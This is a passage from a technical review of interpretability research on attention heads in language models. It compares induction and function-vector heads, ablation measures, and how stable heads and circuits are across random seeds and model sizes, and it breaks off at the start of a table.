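If the replacement raises the probability of "cold" as the opposite of "hot" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The average comes from prompts with many different questions, so it can contain what those prompts share, such as the instruction to give an antonym, but it is unlikely to contain the answer to this particular question.

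Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads by induction score with the top 2 percent by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, that overlap is one to three heads out of about 20. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, each group is a single head. Function-vector heads were also in slightly later layers than induction heads.

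The scores themselves are related, however. In most models, the function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. So an ablation that removes many induction heads, such as the top 10 percent by induction score, will also remove many function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and used mean ablation to remove the top 1 to 20 percent of heads by each score. They then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the effects of the two ablations converged.

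They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had similar effects.

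### Why the two measures disagree

The same ablations mostly gave the opposite ranking when measured by the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure.

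Removing a head can make a model's predictions much worse without changing the token-loss difference, because the measure compares two positions in the same text. Suppose a model's difference is 0.40. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.20 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference is still 0.40. If removing other heads raises the loss by 0.02 at the 50th token and 0.12 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.30. The second group looks more important by this measure, even though removing it raises the loss less at both positions.

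Something similar happens in real models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using three newly trained models with 36 layers of computation each. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer. The second, a "grown" model, started training with four layers and reached 36 by copying layers along the way. The third, a "looped" model, ran one block of eight layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

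In every model, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Kapl and colleagues also plotted the damage at each position in the text after removing 9 percent of heads. It levelled off early when they removed function-vector heads but kept growing with position when they removed induction heads. In the ordinary transformer, removing function-vector heads still hurt prediction of late tokens more, so a larger effect on the token-loss difference did not mean a larger effect on prediction.

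*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* helps explain what the token-loss difference measures. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one model they excluded from the loss any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. This excluded 31.7 percent of tokens and removed most of the reward for copying. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect in a shorter run.

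The ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, while the other model's got worse. Yet the two had similar average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing something new, such as a country's capital: 20.6 percent for the ordinary model and 19.5 percent for the other. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the other model rose to 22.1 percent, while the ordinary model fell to 15.1 percent because part of its earlier score had come from copying answers that happened to be in the prompt.

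The researchers also recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying. The sudden jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The usual token-loss difference therefore mostly reflects copying, so it is unsurprising that induction heads dominate it. The main comparison used one training seed per condition, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

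Yin and Steinhardt found that, in their models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads or function vector heads affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues, however, attributed almost all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models to induction heads. MLPs may explain the discrepancy, since they give a model other ways to use context, but the two studies also used different ablation methods.

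### Does sparing the shared heads understate induction?

Because the induction ablation excludes the strongest function-vector heads, it leaves intact any that also perform induction, and their contribution through induction goes uncounted. Strictly, the experiment measures what induction heads add when the strongest function-vector heads are still working.

The exclusion rule is also not fully even-handed, because the two scores measure different things. The induction score measures where a head attends in random text. The function-vector score measures whether a head's output helps produce right answers, which is close to what the ablation tests, although on different tasks. An induction head that matched loosely and promoted the right kind of answer might therefore earn a high function-vector score. The rule would then leave in place the induction heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy.

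The comparison with random heads may add to the bias. The induction ablation removes none of the top 20 function-vector heads, while removing a random 20 percent of 1,024 heads would remove about four of them, unless the random draw also excluded them. Induction heads could therefore make some contribution of their own even if removing them does only as much damage as removing random heads.

These objections limit the result but do not overturn it. Exclusion spares at most about three of the 20 strongest induction heads in a large model, and in seven of the 12 models it spares none of the top 2 percent. If few-shot accuracy depended heavily on literal induction, removing the strongest induction heads should still have clearly reduced it. It didn't, most likely because these tasks do not much need those heads or because other heads can take over.

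The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In their tasks, the answer is always a label that appears in the prompt, so a model can find a similar example and copy its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova also did not measure function-vector scores, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. Repeating their experiment without removing those heads would show how much of the damage remains.

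The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of induction heads with exclusion, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

Ablating heads in a finished model also cannot show what induction heads did during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

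Two explanations have been proposed for why the induction scores of some function-vector heads fall. Induction may be a simple mechanism that some heads later replace with a better one. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage. The first does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

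Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, which fits the stepping-stone account. Yet in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the model with little reward for copying still developed function-vector heads. When answers were excluded from the examples, it learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. So strong induction heads do not seem to be a prerequisite, though weak ones did form and might have been enough.

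### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads that copy literally might also do looser matching. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* instead found two largely separate sets of heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the standard account. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when the word has several tokens.

The researchers separated the two sets of heads by patching. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model is about to repeat the word. A token induction head needs to promote only "w". The researchers took each head's output at this point, inserted it into a prompt that did not contain the word, and checked whether "ax" became more likely after "w". A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead probably carries information about the whole word. They found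 token induction heads with the same procedure, using random tokens and checking only the next token.

They then removed each set in turn from four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten words and asked for the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms, in the same order. With its token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate as well as before. Removing concept induction heads instead impaired its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on copying nonsense tokens. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either set of heads is enough for that task.

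The contrast is stronger evidence than a single ablation because general damage to the model could explain failure at one task, but not why each ablation leaves intact the task that the other impairs. Results were similar in two other models, while the effects of removing token induction heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

With 32 of its token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase when it should have copied. In one sentence, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase to the end. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line of code.

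These results complicate the dispute over few-shot learning, because a test on repeated random tokens mainly identifies token-copying heads. Removing the heads that score highest on this test can leave much of a model's looser copying intact, and some of that copying may be attributed to function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the strongest concept induction head was also by far the strongest function-vector head, although the two scores were only weakly correlated overall.

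Patching shows that the two types still have different roles in translation. The researchers took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then wrote "child" in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Since the concept induction heads supplied the word and the function-vector heads supplied the target language, in-context learning in translation can't be credited to either type alone.

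The distinction between copying and function vectors is also unclear in arithmetic. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model 16 examples of sums whose answers were all one too high. The intact model continued this pattern 86 percent of the time. After the researchers removed six heads, it went back to ordinary addition and never added the extra one, while removing six random heads made little difference. The circuit resembles an induction circuit, but these heads pass on the operation "add one" rather than a token.

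### Training on extra repetition

Another way to test whether induction heads matter is to train a model on extra examples of copying. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did this in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using a method they call Bi-Induct. They added snippets of 20 random tokens, repeated once, to ordinary training text. The chance of a snippet appearing before each text started at 50 percent and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other versions reversed the second half of the snippet or used a mix of both kinds of snippet. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

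In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number. Average few-shot scores on 14 standard benchmarks differed only within measurement noise at every size. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the next item, the snippets made little difference in the smaller models, and the 1-billion-parameter model did better without them.

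Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make the model depend on it. The results from the smaller models support this, but those from the largest do not, because at that size the version trained only on natural text had stronger induction activity. It had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with six in the version trained on forward copying. The natural-text version also did better on the simple tasks. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and held-out perplexity was worse with them at every model size.

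They then ablated the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer, or equally many random heads. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Forward copying: induction heads | Forward copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
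| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz suggest that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on, while the snippets produce more redundant ones. The selection rule makes this hard to judge. It selects 2 percent of the heads in each layer, which is less than one head because none of these models has more than 24 heads in a layer, so it takes one from every layer. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only three of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score, so most of what the ablation removed there was not induction. The 17 percent improvement from removing random heads is another sign that these figures are noisy.

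### Recalling a list in order

The dual-route results suggest that token induction heads should matter most when a model must reproduce an arbitrary sequence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They listed 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each listed word coming next.

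Five of the eight models clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated word earlier. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, it lowered the probability of that following word from about 0.04 to 0.014, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.069. The base Gemma model is less convincing because removing induction heads lowered the probability from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing random heads also lowered it to 0.005.

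In a second test, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list. The intact instruction-tuned Llama model moved on to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without 50 induction heads and to 0.90 without 50 random heads. With 100 heads removed, the probabilities were 0.12 and 0.21, so by then removing almost any set of heads made the model fail at the task. In the base Llama model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. The Mistral and Gemma models could not reliably do the task even when intact.

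### Redundancy and the choice of control heads

Ablations of a few heads can miss a contribution that several heads share. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit of the right token, and its only rival stays at 0, which gives the right token a probability of 0.998. Removing any one head lowers this to 0.98, so testing the heads one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing two lowers it to 0.88, and the model still picks the right token. Removing all three lowers it to 0.5.

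*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the strongest induction head had little effect on the model's ability to recognise patterns from ten examples, but removing more than three effectively disabled it. Olsson and colleagues had given the same warning about their own ablations of single heads, adding that the layer normalisation before the logits rescales the remaining output, which can further hide the effect of removing a head. Backup heads also hide this effect.

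Removing many heads at once reduces this problem but makes the comparison group more important, since a large enough ablation will damage any model. Crosbie and Shutova matched their random heads to the induction heads by layer. Bajaj and colleagues did not match layers, and chose their random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, which make up almost a third of the heads in Llama. Excluding them gives a cleaner contrast between strong and weak induction heads, but the two groups may also differ in depth and in other functions.

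Bajaj and colleagues' ranking of heads is also open to doubt. They report an average induction score of 0.34 in the base Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. If most heads score nearly the same, a small change in the test could change which ones count as the top 50. Bajaj and colleagues also saw smaller effects when they gave the heads uniform attention than when they switched them off completely.

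A group of heads can also have no overall effect because the effects of individual heads cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads in three Pythia models that responded to the labels in a prompt's examples. Some of these heads, the writers, supported the right answer, and others, the cancellers, suppressed it. In one task with the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the advantage almost unchanged.

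Wang chose these heads by a different test from Yin and Steinhardt's, and the intact model was right only 54.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing between two labels. But removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. If some induction heads also support right answers while others suppress them, their effects could offset each other, making removal of them all look no worse than removing random heads. One group of heads also changed roles between tasks, suppressing right answers in one of the rule tasks but supporting them when the task was to give antonyms.

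## Retraining the same model from different random seeds

Most of these ablations used one trained copy of each model, so they can't show whether another copy would give the same result. The cleanest test is to train the same architecture on the same text again, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the copies is then due to chance. If a property varies from seed to seed, it is unlikely to carry over to a model of another size or family.

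A new seed can change a model's predictions as well as its heads. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The predictions grew more alike while the models were learning how common each word is, then moved apart between about step 256 and step 2,000, as the models began to use context. They then slowly converged again, starting at about the time induction heads form. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun, and on rare words the models ended further apart. Some differences between two seeds' heads may therefore reflect different predictions rather than different ways of computing the same prediction.

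### Matching heads between runs

Bali and colleagues compared attention heads across 26 configurations of GPT-style models, which varied in depth (2, 4, 8 or 12 layers), heads per layer, training algorithm, and whether they had MLPs. They trained 50 copies of each of the 24 smaller configurations and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small, for a total of 1,210 models.

They scored the stability of each head in four steps:

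1. Run two copies on the same prompt, write out each head's attention matrix as one long list of numbers, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the second copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with every other copy, and average the results.

For a head h in run m, this gives

S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σₙ maxₕ′ s(h, h′), for all runs n other than m

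where N is the number of runs, h′ is a head in the same layer of run n, and s is the average similarity from the second step.

Suppose head P in run 1 attends mostly to the previous token. The table compares it with two heads from the same layer of run 2, on a single prompt of three tokens. (The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1.)

| Head | Attention from token 2 to tokens 1, 2 | Attention from token 3 to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Similarity to P |
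|---|---|---|---|
| P, run 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1 |
| Q, run 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.99 |
| R, run 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.73 |

P's best match in run 2 is Q, at 0.99. If run 3 has only heads like R in this layer, P's best match there scores 0.73, so P's stability is (0.99 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.86. That looks high even though run 3 has no previous-token head in the layer.

### The dip in the middle layers

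In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way up. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most still matched best with a head in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

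Heads were more stable in models trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, than in models trained with plain Adam. The improvement was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, and perplexity hardly changed. Bali and colleagues suspect that large query weights make heads unstable. In every configuration with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, though the correlation ranged from −0.96 to −0.03.

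Bali and colleagues also zeroed each head in one copy of a configuration and measured how much perplexity rose. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more. One plausible reason is that heads that attend mostly to an attention sink are easy to match across seeds and can be removed with little effect. But the correlations were small and noisy, and most layers had only 8 or 16 heads. With eight heads, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, they limit the claim to "some deeper layers".

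The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. The team compared residual streams with a different measure, centred kernel alignment, which is high when two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, even if the vectors are rotated. The two scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little.

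### What the stability score misses

The score has no baseline for chance, and unrelated heads can look alike on short prompts. For example, a head that always attends to the first token and one that always attends to the previous token agree only at the first two positions. Their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words. Part of that drop would occur even if the heads recurred equally well at every length.

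Taking the best match also favours common patterns. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the first token, a single such head in another run closely matches all eight. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. The dip could arise partly because distinctive heads have fewer similar heads to match. A one-to-one matching, in which each head can be matched only once, would better separate the two explanations.

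More even attention also raises the similarity score. If one head splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and another splits it 0.1 to 0.9, their similarity is 0.22. If the splits are 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, the heads still have opposite preferences, but their similarity is 0.92. Smaller query weights tend to produce smaller attention scores, which make attention more even. Some of the benefit of AdamW may come from this.

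An average over all heads can also include idle ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two heads in a small transformer that had almost no effect on its behaviour, although their weights were as large as those of active heads. Such heads accounted for much of the difference in weights between seeds, because training didn't push them towards the same solution. Idle heads can't fully explain the middle-layer dip if the unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than their neighbours.

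Heads with similar attention patterns can have different functions. In GPT-2 small, for example, name-movers and negative name-movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on those names' logits. A score based only on attention could match one with the other.

### A direct test of induction heads

Bali and colleagues mainly used 100 passages of 15 to 80 tokens, which ChatGPT wrote in styles ranging from recipes to code. They did not use repeated random tokens or calculate an induction score. In a short passage with little repetition, an induction head has little to match and may attend mostly to a sink. It would then look the same as any other head that does this. The results therefore give little evidence about whether induction heads recur, even though these heads often form in the unstable middle layers.

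Fittschen and colleagues tested for induction heads in three training runs of their 127-million-parameter model, using repeated random tokens. The runs began with identical random weights in the attention layers and MLPs, and the seeds changed only the embeddings, the order of the text and the tokenizer. The three runs produced a total of 12 heads with an induction score above 0.3, but no two runs had one at the same layer and head position.

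That is about what chance would give, since two runs with four induction heads each among 144 would share an address only about one time in nine. Previous-token heads were little more consistent. The three runs had ten between them, and none appeared at the same address in all three. The models used AdamW, so weight decay did not make the addresses consistent either.

Induction heads did recur at the same addresses when the runs started with layers that already contained them. Fittschen and colleagues repeated the test with attention layers and MLPs already trained on English text. Three heads passed the induction test in all three runs, and only one other head passed in any of them. These three were the earlier model's induction heads. When the starting layers had been trained only on matching brackets and contained no induction heads, new ones formed at 19 different addresses.

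### Retrieving a secret code

Xu compared six seeds on a retrieval task. The models had 51 million parameters and 8 layers of 16 heads, and they trained on simple children's stories. Some of the training texts also gave a secret code, chosen from 512 code words, and later asked for it. All six models learned to answer, but Xu's spectral signal picked out different heads in each (layers counted from 0):

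| Seed | Heads with the strongest signal |
|---|---|
| 42 | layer 0: 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| 271 | layer 6: 1, 10; layer 7: 9, 15 |
| 149 | layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7; layer 7: 13 |
| 256 | layer 5: 10; layer 6: 2, 4; layer 7: 6, 13 |
| 123 | layer 5: 5; layer 6: 5, 11; layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | layer 5: 7, 14, 15; layer 7: 0, 5 |

Different head numbers are unremarkable, but a move from the first layer to the last three is not. Xu then removed each of two seeds' heads from both models and measured accuracy on the task, at step 4,000 for seed 42 and step 2,000 for seed 271:

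| Heads removed | Seed 42's model | Seed 271's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's four heads | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Seed 271's four heads | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Other heads in layer 0 | 84.7% | not reported |

Removing seed 271's heads from seed 42's model has no effect. But removing seed 42's heads from seed 271's model has at least as much effect as removing that model's own selected heads, and Xu concludes in the text that both models use seed 42's heads. One of Xu's figure captions says that removing one seed's heads from another seed's model has no effect, which is true only in the first case.

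This would be a strange coincidence. If head numbers are arbitrary, two seeds would produce the same four of 16 heads only once in 1,820 tries. Seed 271's model may instead need its first layer in general, so that removing almost any four heads there would hurt it. The missing control in the last row of the table would show which explanation is right. Without it, the experiment shows that the late heads matter in one model and not in the other, but it doesn't show that the early heads are shared.

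The two models may also use different algorithms. Seed 42's heads can't be standard induction heads, because they are in the first layer and standard induction heads need the output of an earlier head. They put between 14 and 27 percent of their attention on the code word, which a first-layer head could do by learning to recognise the 512 code words, whatever came before them. Seed 271's late heads could use more of the context. That might be why its model reached 66 percent on a harder test with longer gaps and distracting tokens, while seed 42's reached 33 percent. Xu reports detailed attention measurements only for seed 42, so we can only guess which algorithm the other model uses.

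### One head or five

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the causal roles of attention heads in ten training runs of Pythia 160M. They took pairs of indirect-object prompts with different answers and replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this made the model prefer the other prompt's answer on more than 90 percent of 1,000 pairs.

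All ten models were 91 to 99 percent accurate on the task. A single head was sufficient in two of them, four needed two heads, and three needed three. In the last model, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. The best single head was sufficient on 99.4 percent of prompts in one model but only 23.6 percent in another. An ablation or monitor designed around the first model's head would be of little use in the second.

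Counts like these are sensitive to the cut-off, since a head that works on 91 percent of prompts counts as sufficient alone and one that works on 89 percent does not. They also change during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 on, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest sufficient set changed size 12 times between successive snapshots. Part of the difference between seeds may therefore depend on when training stopped.

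Results were more uniform across another set of models, five copies of the GPT-2 small design trained with the same recipe but different seeds. In each copy, no single head was sufficient, but exactly one pair of heads was. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads.

For induction, the search found no sufficient set smaller than 12 heads in any of the ten Pythia runs. In an ablation experiment, Xu removed just two heads from Pythia 160M, and accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.7 to 0.05 percent. Both results are compatible with an induction circuit in which a few heads are essential and many others contribute, since a computation can depend on two heads without those two being enough to carry it out. The two results also come from different tests.

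### A stricter standard, applied to neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the kind of baseline that the head stability score lacks. They compared neurons, the individual units inside MLPs, across five seeds of GPT-2-style models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search on random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the result:

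excess correlation = average best match with neurons − average best match with random mixtures

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess, the average best match minus the baseline, was above 0.5. Only 4.2 percent of neurons met this threshold in GPT-2 small, 1.2 percent in GPT-2 medium and 1.3 percent in Pythia 160M.

These figures don't show that heads recur more reliably than neurons. The 0.70 stability for heads is an average similarity with no baseline subtracted, while the 1 to 5 percent for neurons is the share that pass a strict test. In the three-token example, subtracting the 0.73 similarity of an unrelated head would reduce P's similarity to Q from 0.99 to 0.26.

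Universal neurons were a small share of all neurons, but they usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token, which in effect turns the head on or off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly raised the loss in five GPT-2 models. More than 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal from one training snapshot to the next.

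### Which kinds of match survive

Presence has the best support of the five kinds of match. Trott studied previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, and strong attention to the previous token developed at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Between seeds of the same size, the strongest head's scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99. Any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four seeds of a two-layer attention-only model, although one part of it developed differently in two of them. None of these comparisons includes a model above 410 million parameters.

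Heads of a given type do not keep the same layer and index across seeds, unless one model inherits its weights from another. Their depth is only loosely preserved. In the smallest Pythia model, the previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, while Xu's retrieval heads moved across almost the full depth of the model. The number of heads a task needs was the same in five copies of GPT-2 small but varied from one to at least three in Pythia 160M.

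The induction scores show that heads in models trained from different seeds attend to the same place, but it is still unknown whether they use the same algorithm to find it. Causal roles can change with the seed, at least in identifying indirect objects. It is less clear whether they change for induction, because none of these studies ablated the induction heads in models trained from several seeds and compared the effects.

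## Comparing heads across sizes, model families and architectures

Two training runs of the same model that use different random seeds differ only by chance. Published models can also differ in size, training text and architecture, and any of these could explain why one of them lacks a head type. Size is the easiest to isolate, because Pythia models of every size were trained on the same text with the same batch size.

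### The same tasks at different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Their four tasks were indirect-object identification, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

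Tracing circuits by hand in 154 snapshots of each model would have taken too long, so the researchers automated the search. They used gradients to estimate how the loss would change if the value carried by each connection between two components were replaced with its value from a corrupted prompt. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 percent of the full model's performance. Within each circuit, they scored the heads with existing tests for induction, successor, copy-suppression and name-mover heads, and added up the scores for each type.

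In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, and successor heads emerged at about the same time. Name-movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the indirect-object task. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but how quickly and strongly they emerged varied between models.

This evidence for shared timing is fairly coarse. After the first 1,000 updates, Pythia's snapshots are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so two models could form induction heads a billion tokens apart and still seem to match. Shared training settings may also explain the agreement. Aoyama and colleagues' formula depends on batch size and context length but not on model size, so it predicts the same timing for the whole family. Tigges and colleagues also scaled each model's scores separately, so their curves show when a head type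 emerged but not whether large models have more of it.

Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads limit how fast a model learns, because the heads take about as long to form in a large model as in a small one. That could explain why larger models don't learn faster, but not why the two largest were slower. The team did not search for circuits in those two models.

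### One algorithm, changing heads

A head type can persist while the heads that belong to it change. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show it. The model's performance remained stable.

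To find out whether the model still used the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. They measured how much of each step the expected head types accounted for:

share = total effect of the expected heads / total effect of all heads at that step

A head's effect is the absolute value of the change in the logit difference when path patching replaces that head's output. If S-inhibition heads have a total effect of 1.2 through the name-movers, and all the heads that feed the name-movers have a total effect of 2.0, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60 percent.

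In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 percent of the last step, the direct effect on the output. The shares for the two earlier steps were generally above 50 percent. All three shares stayed fairly steady through training, even as individual heads changed roles. The comparison excludes Pythia 70M because it never learned the task.

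Some details did change with size. The circuit in Pythia 160M had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. Copy suppression also had opposite effects on the same task in different models. It lowers the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia it lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model, much as the negative head does in GPT-2 Medium.

The shares are better evidence that the models follow a common outline than that they use an identical algorithm. Tigges and colleagues relabelled the heads at every snapshot. A head needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate-token attention to count towards the first step, although they also inspected the attention patterns. If the share is 50 percent, other heads do half of the step, and those heads might work differently at different sizes.

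The team measured the overlap between circuits separately, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of components that belong to both circuits divided by the number that belong to either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. The team compared each snapshot with earlier snapshots of the same model and found that circuits in larger models were more stable. Circuit size could explain part of this, since larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Replacing one component lowers the similarity to 0.82 in a circuit of 10, but only to 0.96 in a circuit of 50. The measure can't compare models of different sizes, because a component in one has no fixed counterpart in the other.

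The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation across six models must be above about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Tigges and colleagues think larger models have more heads in the same role, rather than more specialised heads.

### Small induction circuits in three models

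Xu extended the comparison to models from different developers. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are both ordinary transformers, but they were trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer. It therefore uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, but its attention heads are standard.

Each model read 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. A pair of tokens, A B, appeared once in each sequence, and the last token was A. A prediction counted as correct only if the model ranked B first. Xu then removed every head with an induction ratio of at least 50, using the same cut-off for all three models:

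| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
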